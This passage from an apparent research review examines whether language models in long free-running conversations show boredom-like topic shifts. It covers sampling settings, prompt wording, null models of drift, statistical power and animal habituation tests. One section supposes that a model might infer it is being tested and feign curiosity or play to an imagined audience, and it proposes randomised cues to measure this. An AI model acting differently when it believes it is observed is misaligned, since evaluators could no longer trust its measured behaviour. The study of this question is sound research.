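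High temperatures do much more damage when the vocabulary is as large as a real model's. Suppose one sensible token has a logit of 12 and 100,000 nonsense tokens each have a logit of 0. At temperature 1, the sensible token has a probability of 62%. At temperature 2, its probability falls to 0.4%, so the next token will almost certainly be nonsense.

Truncation rules remove unlikely tokens before the software picks one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. That set can contain a single token when one token is very likely, and around a thousand when the probability is spread across many. The paper found that text from top-k sampling was more predictable than human writing, while text sampled from the whole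 vocabulary was less predictable.

In our example, setting p to 0.95 excludes "violin" at temperature 1 but keeps it at temperature 2, where the other three words add up to only 93.6%. If the software truncates before applying the temperature, it excludes "violin" in both cases. Two studies can therefore report the same temperature and the same p but sample from different sets of words.

### How a penalty can imitate a taste for novelty

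Many samplers also penalize tokens that have already appeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for this repetition penalty, which divides a used token's logit by a factor θ if the logit is positive and multiplies it by θ if the logit is negative. θ is typically 1.1 to 1.3. The penalty is the same whether the token has appeared once or fifty times. For example, at temperature 1, a θ of 1.3 can lower the probability of repeating "lamp" from 66% to 49%.

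OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a page of documentation for developers, describes two penalties that subtract from the logit:

new logit = z(v) − c(v) × frequency penalty − presence penalty (the last term only if c(v) > 0)

Here c(v) is the number of times the software has already sampled token v. If "lamp" has appeared four times and both penalties are 0.5, its logit drops from 3 to 0.5 and its probability drops to 14%, so "fire" becomes the most likely token at 61%.

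A hypothetical subject that depends on one keyword shows how this affects topic shifts. At each step the model either repeats the keyword, which starts with a logit advantage of 3, or picks a word that opens a new subject. The table compares a frequency penalty of 0.3 with a presence penalty of 0.5.

| Earlier uses of the keyword | Chance of leaving, frequency penalty | Chance of leaving, presence penalty |
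|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 18% | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 8% |
| 15 | 82% | 8% |

The frequency penalty makes the leaving hazard rise steeply, although nothing in the model tracks how much is left to say about the subject. It also discourages returns to old subjects, because the counts for their keywords don't reset. The effect on topics should be weaker in practice than in this example, because real subjects have many keywords and a model can avoid the penalty by writing "lantern" instead of "lamp". It would still be in the direction expected from boredom.

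Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*. They gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B a competition maths question at temperature 0 with a frequency penalty of 0.3. The model repeated one token until the penalty grew too large, then switched to repeating another. In long texts, a frequency penalty also effectively bans common words, and the writing breaks down. Their own penalty uses the principle behind gzip. It applies to repeated sequences within a fixed-length window of recent text, so it does not keep growing as the text gets longer.

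Ginart and colleagues note that sampling rules of this kind are related to a theory that defines curiosity as progress in prediction or compression. That is a reason to switch the penalties off in a study of boredom, since otherwise some of the curiosity would come from the sampler. If a penalty has to stay on, researchers should find out whether it counts only newly sampled tokens or the whole context. When every turn is a separate request, the first kind starts from zero each turn, while the second builds up over the run.

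### Five temperatures

Kong and colleagues ran four models for 200 rounds at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2, with three runs per model at each setting. Between temperatures 0 and 2, the vocabulary of Phi-4 grew about 36-fold and that of GPT-4-mini about 21-fold. Over the same range, average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 in Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 in GPT-4-mini. The embeddings of separate runs also became nearly indistinguishable, with cross-run distance falling from 0.45 to 0.02 in Phi-4 and from 0.27 to 0.04 in GPT-4-mini.

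Much of the new vocabulary came from incoherent text. By round 2, a Phi-4 instance was stringing together "Pentagon", "pastoral", "Tiffany" and fragments of code. The first block of such a run was already incoherent, and one large block of random tokens probably has much the same embedding as another, so a distance of 0.02 doesn't mean that the run kept to its subject. Kong and colleagues do not take the result as evidence that higher temperatures generally reduce the variety of meaning.

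The settings in between are harder to interpret. This table shows how the average distance from start differed from its value at 0.9, the experiment's standard setting.

| Model | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.022 | +0.046 | +0.062 | +0.007 |
| GPT-4-mini | −0.004 | +0.042 | −0.008 | −0.089 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.027 | −0.046 | −0.058 | −0.047 |
| Phi-4 | −0.022 | −0.074 | −0.080 | −0.145 |

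Kong and colleagues describe the pattern as roughly an inverted U, with runs moving furthest at intermediate temperatures. They tentatively suggest that moderate randomness lets a conversation move while staying coherent enough to build on. GPT-4-mini fits this description, peaking at 0.5. Luna and Phi-4 instead have an isolated peak at 0.9. Every other setting is compared with the same three runs at 0.9, so one unusually wide-ranging run there could have created the peak. Only Phi-4's drop at temperature 2 is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

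Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove chance variation between runs. Runs at temperature 0 still diverged because each began with newly assigned names for the three instances, and these names entered the context. In Phi-4, separate runs were slightly further apart at temperature 0 than at 0.9, though not significantly. Commercial services add more variation. OpenAI describes its outputs as non-deterministic by default and offers a seed setting that makes them only "mostly" repeatable.

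Raising the temperature helps with short, separate answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 15 answers per question at temperatures from 0.2 to 2 and found that higher temperatures gave more varied sets. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), which scores both originality and quality, the novelty of OLMo-7B's answers rose with temperature, then fell as quality collapsed. The best temperature differed between tasks. In a long run, bad tokens stay in the context and errors accumulate, so we expect the useful range of temperatures to be narrower than for short answers.

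Low temperatures, by contrast, can cause repetition. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping. According to Ginart and colleagues, the open reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid degenerate repetition. Looping in a run at temperature 0.2 may therefore be due more to the setting than to the model.

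Some models ignore the temperature setting altogether. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported for Claude Opus 4.7 and ignores them if a request includes them. An experimenter could request five different temperatures and get the same condition five times. A quick check is to request a temperature of 2 and see whether the text degrades. In the trials of Kong and colleagues, Luna's distance from start was about the same at 2 as at 0.5, and their examples of broken text all come from the other three models. This could mean that Luna is robust to temperature or that the setting never reached it.

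### Longer messages and avoidance decoding

Kong and colleagues also raised the limit on each message from 200 to 1,500 tokens. Distance from start did not change reliably in any of the four models, but separate runs became more alike in three of them, by 0.08 to 0.20. Part of this increase may come from block size, because longer messages make each ten-round block larger.

A more direct attempt to force variety used a method called history-conditioned avoidance decoding, with Llama 3 8B. At each step the software took between 5 and 15 of the most probable tokens, with more candidates when the model was less certain. It then gave each candidate a score:

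score = (1 − α) × probability − α × similarity to recent messages

The weight α also rose with the model's uncertainty. "Recent messages" meant at most six messages from the previous three rounds. The software always chose the highest-scoring candidate.

Vocabulary grew, but the average distance from the start was 0.110, compared with 0.144 under ordinary sampling, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Cross-run distance fell from 0.214 to 0.108, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

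This result is surprising for a method that penalizes repetition, but the design may help explain it. A model that avoids only the last three rounds can repeat what it wrote five rounds ago, which would produce a longer loop. The experiment also removed the randomness of ordinary sampling by always taking the top-scoring candidate, so it changed two things at once. A control that takes the most probable token without any avoidance would separate their effects.

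### What different prompts ask for

Prompts for free-running transcripts can all sound open and still request different things. "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want" gives permission, while "Explore freely" asks the model to explore. A model that changes subject after the second prompt may only be following instructions, and Szeider's instruction to explore has the same problem. The two-copy runs on the Alignment Forum used five starting prompts, including both kinds, and each model ended up in roughly the same state with all of them. That suggests the difference in wording matters little for where a run ends, but the post doesn't count how often the subject changed along the way.

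Giving both copies the role of helpful assistant, as in the post's standard runs, has a more visible effect. In one run, two copies of GPT-5.2 designed a career plan and then asked each other for the details of a job that neither had. The role can't be the only reason that runs settle, because distance from start also levelled off under Kong and colleagues' standard prompt, which doesn't mention assistants.

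There is less evidence on what happens when a prompt reveals that the partner is an AI. In the closest comparison in the Alignment Forum post, one copy played a human user. That set-up produced the conversation about a spreadsheet and fantasy football. Grok dropped the cosmic language of its usual runs, but Claude still finished with a long goodbye in which the imaginary user closed the laptop. In a simulated forum for AI agents, Claude started discussing consciousness after about 20 turns. These runs differ in much more than the partner's identity. A clean comparison would change only one phrase in the prompt, so that it describes the partner as "a person", "another AI", "a copy of you" or not at all.

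### Six alternative prompts

Kong and colleagues replaced their standard prompt with six others:

- Anti-repetition: the prompt calls earlier text "a blacklist, not a seed" and demands a new direction in at least three respects, such as topic, setting and format.
- Workspace: the instances share a room with tables, whiteboards and casual chatter, and have no set goals.
- History: every message must introduce a new topic from before 1900 and explain how it differs from earlier ones.
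- Personas: one instance attends to sensations, one to structure and one to narrative.
- Biographies: the instances receive the life stories of three scholars, Herbert Simon, Judea Pearl and Deborah Mayo.
- Brainstorming: an explorer, a critic and a "branch keeper" develop research ideas and try not to converge.

The table shows the change in average distance from start compared with the standard prompt. An asterisk marks differences that remain significant after correction. Only two of the models were given the biographies.

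| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-repetition | +0.019 | +0.089 | +0.050 | +0.058 |
| Workspace | +0.081 | +0.027 | −0.012 | +0.044 |
| History | +0.056 | −0.001 | −0.039 | −0.010 |
| Personas | −0.019 | −0.018 | −0.014 | −0.086 |
| Biographies | – | −0.034 | −0.069* | – |
| Brainstorming | −0.024 | −0.040 | −0.106* | −0.112* |

No prompt raised the distance significantly in any single model, but the anti-repetition prompt raised it in all four, by 0.054 on average, with a standard error of about 0.019 if we treat the models as independent. We should discount this somewhat, because we picked this prompt out of six after seeing the results, and each model contributed only three runs per prompt. It is still the best sign in these trials that wording can keep a run moving to new material. Even if the effect is real, it isn't evidence about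 boredom, because the prompt tells the model to change direction.

The brainstorming prompt did worst, even though it included an instruction to keep ideas diverse. It gave every run the same task, which would keep later blocks close to the first one and separate runs close to each other. Cross-run distance fell by about 0.2 in three of the four models. The personas also made runs more alike, significantly in three models, perhaps because every run had the same three characters.

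The history prompt exposes a weakness in the measure. A model that followed it would change topic with every message, for example from medieval guilds to Ottoman maps to whaling ledgers. Each ten-round block would then mix many historical topics written to the same template, and such mixtures have similar embeddings. Distance from start could therefore stay flat while the topic changed dozens of times per block. Kong and colleagues do not report how often the topic changed under this prompt, so we can't tell whether the models ignored the instruction or the measure failed to detect the changes.

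### A named topic and a list of forbidden behaviours

The Alignment Forum post also describes an attempt to steer GPT-5.2 away from its habit of designing frameworks by asking two copies to talk about climbing. They began with ordinary questions about style and level, then moved on to why gyms grade routes differently, which they treated as a problem of calibrating scales. They eventually repeated "Gym grades are super local" to each other, then an even shorter version of it.

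Next, the experimenter wrote a system prompt that banned nine things, including protocols, version numbers, code, decision trees and talk about how AI systems think, and asked for natural conversation. The copies started by discussing the feeling of being busy but not satisfied. By turn 22 they had built a branching system for choosing a ten-minute task, and the last message was a set of rules for writing a paragraph.

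In three runs with both the prohibitions and the topic in the prompt, the conversations stayed on climbing. In late turns the model was still analysing, step by step, how a slipping foot leads to a failing grip, much as it usually analyses systems. So the wording changed the subject and may have prevented the loop, but the style stayed the same each time. These conversations would count as sustained engagement on a topic counter, but they might score as repetitive as the others on a measure of conversational tactics.

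### Trimming the prompt

In *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) varied how much information the prompt contained. They took 20 situations from a simulated town of AI characters and had Llama 3 8B generate a conversation for each one ten times. With the full prompt, the ten versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.791, and raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1 did not change it. Removing the characters' memories from the prompt lowered the similarity to 0.736, and also removing their profiles, previous conversations and surroundings lowered it to 0.511.

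Kong and colleagues' runs, by contrast, became more alike without long-term memory. The results differ because Chu and colleagues gave all ten versions the same memories, which pulled them together, whereas each of Kong and colleagues' runs had built up its own.

The order of information in the prompt also mattered. When Chu and colleagues put the current conversation first and the profiles last, the final message was a duplicate in 66.5% of conversations, up from 7.9%. But average similarity between versions fell slightly, to 0.747, so the looping conversations were rated as more diverse on the embedding score.

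### Could the model suspect a test?

A prompt that offers unlimited freedom and no purpose is unlike most requests a model receives, so a model could infer that someone is running an experiment. It might then feign curiosity, or talk about its own nature because it predicts that readers will be interested. None of the prompt comparisons above measured this. Counting remarks about being tested would be a useful but imperfect first measure, because a model might make them only after running out of other things to say, and it can infer that it is being tested without mentioning it.

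Varying the cues at random would be more informative. Some runs could include a line saying that researchers will read the transcript, some a line of similar length about routine logging, and some neither. Telling the model "this is not a test" is a poor control because it raises the idea of a test. If the rate of topic shifts changed with the cue, researchers would know that their measurements depend partly on an imagined audience.

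### A minimal crossed design

Three runs per condition are enough to detect only very large effects. In the trials with GPT-4-mini, the standard error of a difference between two conditions was about 0.04. A true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.11, to have an 80% chance of being detected. That is almost as large as the model's average distance from start under the standard settings. The many non-significant results therefore don't show that settings and wording have no effect.

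A crossed design, which tests every combination of settings, makes better use of each run. Kong and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so they could not see whether, say, an anti-repetition prompt works better at a higher temperature. A small version could look like this:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7, 1 and 1.2 |
| Wording | Permission only; permission plus a request to explore; plus the assistant role; plus the information that the partner is a copy |
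| Model | Three models from different companies that apply the temperature setting |
| Runs per combination | 10, using five paraphrases of each wording twice |

This makes 36 combinations and 360 runs. If runs vary as much as GPT-4-mini's did, ten runs per combination can detect a difference of about 0.06 between two combinations. Comparing two wordings across all temperatures and models uses 90 runs per wording and can detect a difference of about 0.02. The paraphrases keep the result from depending on one peculiar sentence. All penalties should be off in these 360 runs. A further 30 runs at temperature 1 with a frequency penalty of 0.3 should be used to measure how much the penalty alone raises the leaving hazard.

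To let others interpret or repeat the runs, researchers should publish:

- the exact model version, the service that ran it, the dates, and any identifier for the service's configuration, such as the system fingerprint that OpenAI returns
- temperature, truncation and penalties, including defaults, the order in which the software applies them and which text the penalties count
- evidence that the service applied the settings
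- the complete system prompt, first message, names, tool descriptions and chat template
- the token limit per message and the share of messages that reached it
- what the model could see at each turn, and whether it could end the run
- random seeds, the number of runs per combination, and every run they discarded, with the reason

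## What would drift alone look like?

A novelty curve is hard to interpret without knowing what a process that can't be bored would produce. Statisticians call such a process a null model. If a null model reproduces a pattern, the pattern isn't evidence of boredom. If it doesn't, the transcript differs from that model, but the difference could have many causes. The table lists four null models for free-running transcripts.

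| Null model | How to build it | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled turns | Put a run's own turns in random order | The content of every turn | All effects of order |
| Random walk | Add a random step to the last position in embedding space | The typical step size | Topics, and any limit on how far the text can go |
| Pulled-back walk | Do the same, but shrink the offset from a centre at every turn | The step size and the overall spread | Topics, and any change in behaviour over the run |
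| Topic chain | At every turn, switch topic with a fixed probability | The average dwell time and common topic sequences | Any effect of how long a topic has lasted or how much it still yields |

Shuffling controls for what a run is about. *How the stimulus influences mind wandering in semantically rich task contexts* applied this control to 217 pairs of consecutive thoughts by re-pairing each first thought with one from another episode in the same person. Consecutive thoughts were more closely related than these random pairs, so the link wasn't just due to each person's favourite subjects.

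But shuffling is a weak test. Any text whose neighbouring turns are related will differ from its shuffled version, including text from a random walk. Shuffling also can't test a Vendi score for the whole run, because that score ignores order.

In a random walk, the average squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. *The flow of ideas in word embeddings* (2023) compared this prediction with texts by Shakespeare and H. G. Wells, averaging the squared distance over all pairs of sentences a given number of sentences apart. At short gaps, the squared distance rose faster than in a random walk. This "ballistic" growth is typical of steady movement in one direction. At longer gaps, a random walk is a poor model of any text, because embeddings usually have length 1. The squared distance is then twice the cosine distance and can't grow forever.

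A variation is to take a path's own steps and randomize their sizes or directions. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (2022) did this with changes in word meaning. For English words, squared displacement grew roughly as time to the power 0.44, compared with a power of 1 for a random walk. Shuffling the step directions brought the growth much closer to that of a random walk, which suggests that later steps in the real paths partly undid earlier ones.

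### A walk that is pulled back

The pulled-back walk has this property built in. Each position keeps a fraction f of its last offset from a centre and adds a random step:

offset at turn t + 1 = f × offset at turn t + random step

In a transcript, the centre might be the subject a model writes about most or its usual style. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses a similar equation to describe how far a model's replies diverge from a reference model's during a conversation. In its experiments, the divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing without limit. Kong and colleagues also compare their runs, only as an analogy, to an object on a spring, which is pulled back harder the further it moves from rest.

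Let v be the long-run variance, meaning the average squared length of the offset once the walk has settled. After k turns, a fraction f^k of the earlier offset remains, so the expected squared displacement is

v + v − 2v f^k = 2v(1 − f^k)

With f = 0.9, half the plateau is reached in about 6.6 turns, because 0.9 to the power 6.6 is about 0.5.

| Turns since the start | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
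| Share of the plateau | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

The curve of distance from the start looks flat after 50 turns, but the walk has not slowed down. The expected squared distance between neighbouring turns is 10% of the plateau both at the beginning and after a thousand turns. The curve levels off because the walk keeps moving around the same region.

This null model would produce the plateau that Kong and colleagues found. They fitted an exponential curve to the first 50 rounds, and a pulled-back walk also follows an exponential curve.

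A run that hasn't levelled off may still be a pulled-back walk. Ko and Geiping report that their debates kept moving away from the initial topic over 20 turns, even as the wording became more repetitive. With f = 0.95, a pulled-back walk would have reached only 64% of its plateau by then, so 20 turns are too few to distinguish a pulled-back walk from one without a centre.

An unusual opening can also make movement decline, even if later turns lose no variety. Suppose f is 0.9 and a run starts far from its centre, at a squared offset of 10v. The first step has an expected squared length of 0.29v because it includes a large pull towards the centre. Once the walk has settled, the expected squared length is 0.20v. Nearly all of this decline happens within 20 turns.

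The plateau therefore can't show narrowing, but other evidence could, such as a spread within equal-sized blocks that keeps falling after the opening move. Kong and colleagues found lower Vendi scores and fewer effective topics in late text, which is the right kind of evidence. Comparing the middle third of each run with the last third would largely remove the effect of the opening.

### Jumps at a fixed rate

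A topic chain jumps from one topic to another. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) cites an average of 12 turns per topic in 215 American telephone conversations, so we can set a realistic switching probability of 1/12, or about 8%, per turn. The leaving hazard is flat, meaning that this probability stays the same however long the topic has lasted.

We can work out the distance curve for such a chain with the averages from Kong and colleagues, 0.412 for messages on the same topic and 0.677 for messages on different topics. If the chain never returns to a topic,

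expected distance after k turns = 0.412 + 0.265 × (1 − (11/12)^k)

This gives 0.43 after one turn, 0.58 after twelve and 0.67 after fifty. Apart from the added constant, the formula is the same as for a pulled-back walk with f = 11/12, so a curve of average distances can't show whether a transcript moved gradually from one subject to the next or jumped.

The sizes of individual steps are more informative, since a topic chain should have many small steps and a few large ones. In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 1,100 people's accounts of the Cinderella story and of daily routines. The largest steps were larger than those in a smoothed version of the same paths. Smoothing also removes random noise from the embeddings, which could explain part of the difference. But people paused longer between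 utterances that were further apart in the story or routine, so the jumps seem at least partly real.

A process with a fixed chance of leaving a subject can still look as if it leaves when the subject is exhausted. When people list as many animals as they can, they tend to name them in groups, such as pets and then farm animals. One explanation is that they leave a group when new names become hard to find. *Probabilistic modeling of the semantic fluency task with extended Markov networks* describes an alternative by Abbott and colleagues, in which a walker moves at random between linked words and skips any it has already named. The links then produce the groups without any decision to switch. *Walking across Wikipedia* tested a similar walker on a network built from Wikipedia. Like people, it tended to name similar animals close together, but this stopped when the links were scrambled.

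Suppose a group has ten animals. At every step, the walker has a 10% chance of leaving the group and otherwise lands on one of the ten at random. If we count only newly named animals, the chance that the next one comes from outside the group is 11% after one name, 18% after five and 53% after nine. This chance rises because more of the walker's steps within the group land on animals it has already named, while its chance of leaving at each step stays at 10%. Removing repeated turns from a transcript before measuring dwell time would create the same false rise in the chance of leaving a topic, so repeats should stay in the count.

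### Can drift explain human conversation?

Schmidt and colleagues considered whether drift could explain the topic shifts that readers marked in 200 video calls between strangers. If so, the content wanders at random, and readers mark a new topic whenever it has moved too far from the last label. They reject this explanation partly because similarity drops sharply at the marked shifts. However, the steps of a random walk also vary in size, and readers might mark the largest ones. Simulating such a walk and marking its largest steps would show how sharp a drop to expect from drift alone.

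Schmidt and colleagues also argue that topics follow one another in a non-random order. For example, talk about COVID-19 might often lead to news and politics. They shuffled the topics within each conversation 1,000 times and found that the real transitions differed from what topic frequencies alone would predict by significantly more than the shuffled ones did.

These arguments count against a featureless random walk but not against a topic chain, because a chain with a fixed switching probability also has sharp boundaries and can favour particular sequences of topics. Neither result concerns how long a topic had lasted when the speakers left it. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that strangers search for common ground much as animals forage for food. That would resemble the functional theory of boredom if pairs left a topic when it stopped yielding anything, but their analysis doesn't test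 whether they did.

They also found that different pairs of speakers say similar things at the beginning of a topic, then diverge, then become more similar again near its end. Pulled-back walks from the same starting point would also diverge and then level off, but they wouldn't come back together. The statistical support for this return is a fitted quadratic curve, which can turn upwards even when the data only level off. A return at the end of a whole conversation is easier to explain, because people say goodbye in similar ways.

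### People thinking alone

A person thinking alone is a closer match for a single model than people in conversation, who can change the subject for each other. In *Dynamics of the stream of thought* (Kérébel and Sackur, 2026), 61 people let their minds wander for two to three minutes at a time and pressed a key when their thoughts changed topic. Topics lasted about 20 seconds on average.

If the probability of switching were fixed, the shortest durations would be the most common. The durations instead fitted a model in which something builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and triggers a change. In that model, the chance of switching starts very low and rises. Part of this could come from the method, because people need time to notice a new thought before they can notice that it has changed. Kérébel and Sackur also leave open what builds up. It could be dissatisfaction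 with the current thought, but a simple timer would fit as well.

Mildner and Tamir (2024), in *Why do we think?*, studied how the content of thoughts changes before a jump to a new topic. They had 1,679 people speak or type their thoughts as they came, and used software to divide the 3,359 records into topics. Thoughts contained less and less detail about specific events as a jump approached, and the most detail just after it. The functional theory predicts this pattern if such detail keeps a person engaged. But the effect was tiny, with a standardized slope of −0.022, which corresponds to roughly 0.05% of the variance.

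By contrast, words related to the pandemic, a common concern at the time, became more frequent before a jump (slope 0.064), although Mildner and Tamir had expected a decline. A researcher who defined "yield" after seeing the data could have concluded either that it falls before a jump or that it rises.

In *Thinking through the past, present, and future*, Bainbridge, Rosen and Dale studied drift in the writing of undergraduates, who typed their thoughts for ten minutes at a time about life before, during and after the pandemic. They used convergence entropy to compare each ten-word window with later windows in the same text. Entropy rose quickly at first and then mostly levelled off, so a near-plateau in drift is not unique to language models. Texts about the future drifted the most.

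### Is Reddit a fair comparison?

Kong and colleagues compared six Reddit threads with models discussing the same questions, keeping exactly 20,000 tokens of each discussion. The averages below are over four models.

| Measure | Reddit | Models | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first 200 tokens | 0.507 | 0.367 | 0.140 (0.109 to 0.160) |
| Vendi score divided by number of items | 0.562 | 0.249 | 0.313 (0.270 to 0.353) |

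Each Vendi score came from 20 chunks of text. The human threads had as much variety as about 11 completely different chunks, and the model discussions had as much as about 5. The human text moved further from its start than the model text did for all six questions.

However, a Reddit thread has many authors, who often answer the question without engaging with each other. This shows in the other comparison, between whole messages from 2,000 threads and model runs that had no set topic. The second Reddit comment was already 0.690 away from the first on average, and the 92nd was only slightly further, at 0.748. For the models, the distance grew from 0.283 to 0.458, so after the second message they moved further than the people did. The threads resemble separate answers in shuffled order more than a walk. The Reddit advantage therefore mostly reflects how much strangers differ from each other,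 not how long a few people can keep finding new things to say.

Kong and colleagues tried to correct for the number of contributors, which reduced the difference in distance to 0.126 and the difference in Vendi score to 0.225. But every model group had three members and the threads had many more contributors, so the correction must largely extrapolate to a three-person discussion that the data don't contain. Kong and colleagues describe it as a sensitivity check, not a matched comparison.

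The change over time is better evidence of narrowing. From the first three-tenths of the text to the last, the normalized Vendi score rose by 0.025 in the human threads and fell by 0.015 in the model discussions. But the fall is only 0.3 of a distinct chunk out of 20, and new commenters joining the threads could explain the human rise.

Chats between small groups of people would be a fairer comparison. Researchers could also build an artificial thread from the first replies of many independent model runs. If this thread scored close to Reddit threads, most of the human advantage would come from having a new author for nearly every comment.

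*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compares simulated chats with two collections of human conversations. Consecutive messages were more alike in the simulated chats, including consecutive messages by the same speaker. This is evidence that simulated chats are more repetitive, though message length may account for part of the difference.

### Base models and single-author text

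Base models are another possible baseline. Kang and colleagues found that base models' continuations of Reddit discussions varied more in wording and meaning than those of their instruction-tuned versions. But they compared different continuations of the same text, so the result doesn't show that a single long run would stay more varied. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also found that instruction tuning reduces variety, but its base models often produced text that was repetitive or wasn't a story.

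A base model is therefore a useful comparison but not a null model. If it switches topics when a subject is exhausted, just as its assistant version does, assistant training can't be the only cause. But the base model might have learned this pattern from human writing, since people change the subject when they get bored.

Texts by a single author avoid the problem of Reddit's many contributors. *Scale-Dependent Semantic Dynamics Revealed by Allan Deviation* compared 802 human texts with texts that five older models wrote from the same prompts. It measured how much the average step between sentences varies from one stretch of text to the next. For a memoryless process, this variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the stretch length. The human and model curves were similar over short stretches. The human curve departed from its initial slope at 37 sentences, and the model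 curves did so at 13 to 26.

The paper takes this as a sign that models run out of different ideas sooner, but it also reports that the difference is harder to see when position is measured relative to text length. If the model texts were shorter, their length alone might explain much of the result. A baseline for free-running transcripts needs human texts of the same length, preferably diaries or freewriting, because essayists plan and revise.

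### Why runs are the unit

All these comparisons depend on how many independent observations there are, and neighbouring turns are not independent. In a pulled-back walk with f = 0.9, the average of 200 turns is only about as precise as the average of 11 independent ones:

effective number of turns = n × (1 − f) / (1 + f)

The study by Bainbridge and colleagues shows how large the problem can get. Its main analysis treated 2,106,074 comparisons between windows as independent, although they came from 89 writers. With three texts per writer, that is about 7,900 comparisons per text. If comparisons from the same text had a correlation of just 0.001, the true standard error would be about three times the reported one, and the test statistic for the difference between past and future would drop from 3.05 to about 1, well within the range of chance.

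Kong and colleagues handle this better in some places than in others. Their confidence interval for the plateau treats the 15 runs as the observations, but the error bars in their intervention charts pool 60 blocks from three runs. If nearly all the variation were between runs, the standard error behind those bars would be about five times too small. Their regressions do allow for correlation within runs, but such corrections are unreliable with so few runs. For cross-run distance, they treat pairs of runs as the units, although any two of the three pairs share a run.

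With three runs, even the uncertainty is hard to estimate. For Phi-4, the estimated standard error of cross-run distance was 0.108 with three runs and 0.033 with six, a much bigger drop than doubling the sample should produce. The next table shows the 95% margin of error for an average, in multiples of the standard deviation between runs.

| Number of runs | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
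| Margin of error | ±2.5 | ±1.05 | ±0.72 | ±0.47 |

Simulations from a null model should have the same limits as the real data. Researchers can estimate the model's settings from the real runs, simulate many experiments with the same number and length of runs, and calculate the same measure for each. If they simulate text by splicing together passages on known topics, they can also run it through the same topic-detection software, so that false boundaries affect the real and simulated runs alike. A result is evidence against drift only if few simulated experiments produce one as extreme.

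## Which tests could tell disengagement from drift?

Comparing a run with null models can show that it isn't simple drift, but not why the language model changed subject. It may have left lighthouses because it had little more to say, because an earlier turn mentioned bees, or because its training made it likely to change subject every few turns. To find out, researchers have to change something and see what the model does next. People who study animals also have to work this way, and two of their methods suggest tests for transcripts.

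### Habituation or fatigue?

A cat turns towards a ringing bell at first, but stops after many rings. It may have learned to ignore the bell, or its ears or muscles may be tired. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* describes how the cat can turn towards the bell again if a mouse runs past before the next ring. This suggests the cat had learned to ignore the bell, because seeing a mouse wouldn't relieve tired ears or muscles.

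Psychologists call the learned decline habituation and the return of the response dishabituation. According to *Habituation to pain*, Thompson and Spencer drew up the first list of habituation's characteristics, and Rankin and colleagues updated the definition in 2009. Their definition covers only declines that result from repeated stimulation and don't involve tired senses or muscles.

*Learning in Plants* lists eight characteristics of habituation, and *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* explains what several of them predict for an animal working for a reward. Six of the eight have a plausible counterpart in a transcript.

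| Characteristic | In an animal | In a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Decline with repetition | A rat works less and less for the same reward | Each turn on a subject adds less |
| Spontaneous recovery | After a long break, the rat works harder again | The old subject yields more after a stretch on something else |
| Faster decline each time | The rat slows down sooner on day five than on day one | The subject runs dry sooner on every return |
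| Generalization | The cat also ignores a similar bell | Moving from lamps to lenses restores less than moving to bees |
| Dishabituation | The cat notices the bell again after seeing the mouse | An interruption restores output on the old subject |
| Habituation of dishabituation | The mouse has less effect each time | Repeated interruptions help less and less |

The test for spontaneous recovery needs some adjustment for language models. A rat may recover after an hour's rest, but a model that receives the same text an hour later assigns the same probabilities to the next token. Recovery in a transcript has to come from adding other text in between or removing some of the old text.

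An experiment on fruit flies shows why such tests need a control. In *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*, the experimenters exposed flies to an odour until they stopped jumping, shook some of them for 75 seconds, and tried the odour again. When the exposures were at least a minute apart, the shaken flies recovered more than flies left to recover unshaken. When the exposures were closer together, the two groups recovered about equally, which suggests the flies had been tired. Without the unshaken flies, the experimenters could have mistaken recovery through rest for dishabituation.

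The habituation test can show that a model's flat output is specific to one subject, but it can't show a pull towards other subjects, so even a clear case of habituation doesn't establish boredom. A cat that ignores a bell doesn't necessarily want anything else, and the list of eight characteristics comes from an article about learning in *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched.

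### Bored or apathetic mink?

Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, looked for that pull. They reasoned that a bored animal should show more interest in all stimuli, even unpleasant ones, and an apathetic animal should show less. An animal that had only lost its capacity for pleasure should show less interest in rewards.

Their 29 mink had lived for about seven months in one of two kinds of cage. Sixteen had a plain wire cage with a nest box. The other 13 had the same cage plus a tunnel to a larger one with running water, shelves and objects to play with. Over eight days, Meagher and Mason presented up to ten stimuli to each mink for five minutes apiece:

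- Aversive: a puff of air, an eagle silhouette, a handling glove and bobcat urine.
- Ambiguous: a plastic bottle, a maraca, peppermint scent and a scented candle.
- Rewarding: a moving toothbrush to chase and, for males only, female faeces.

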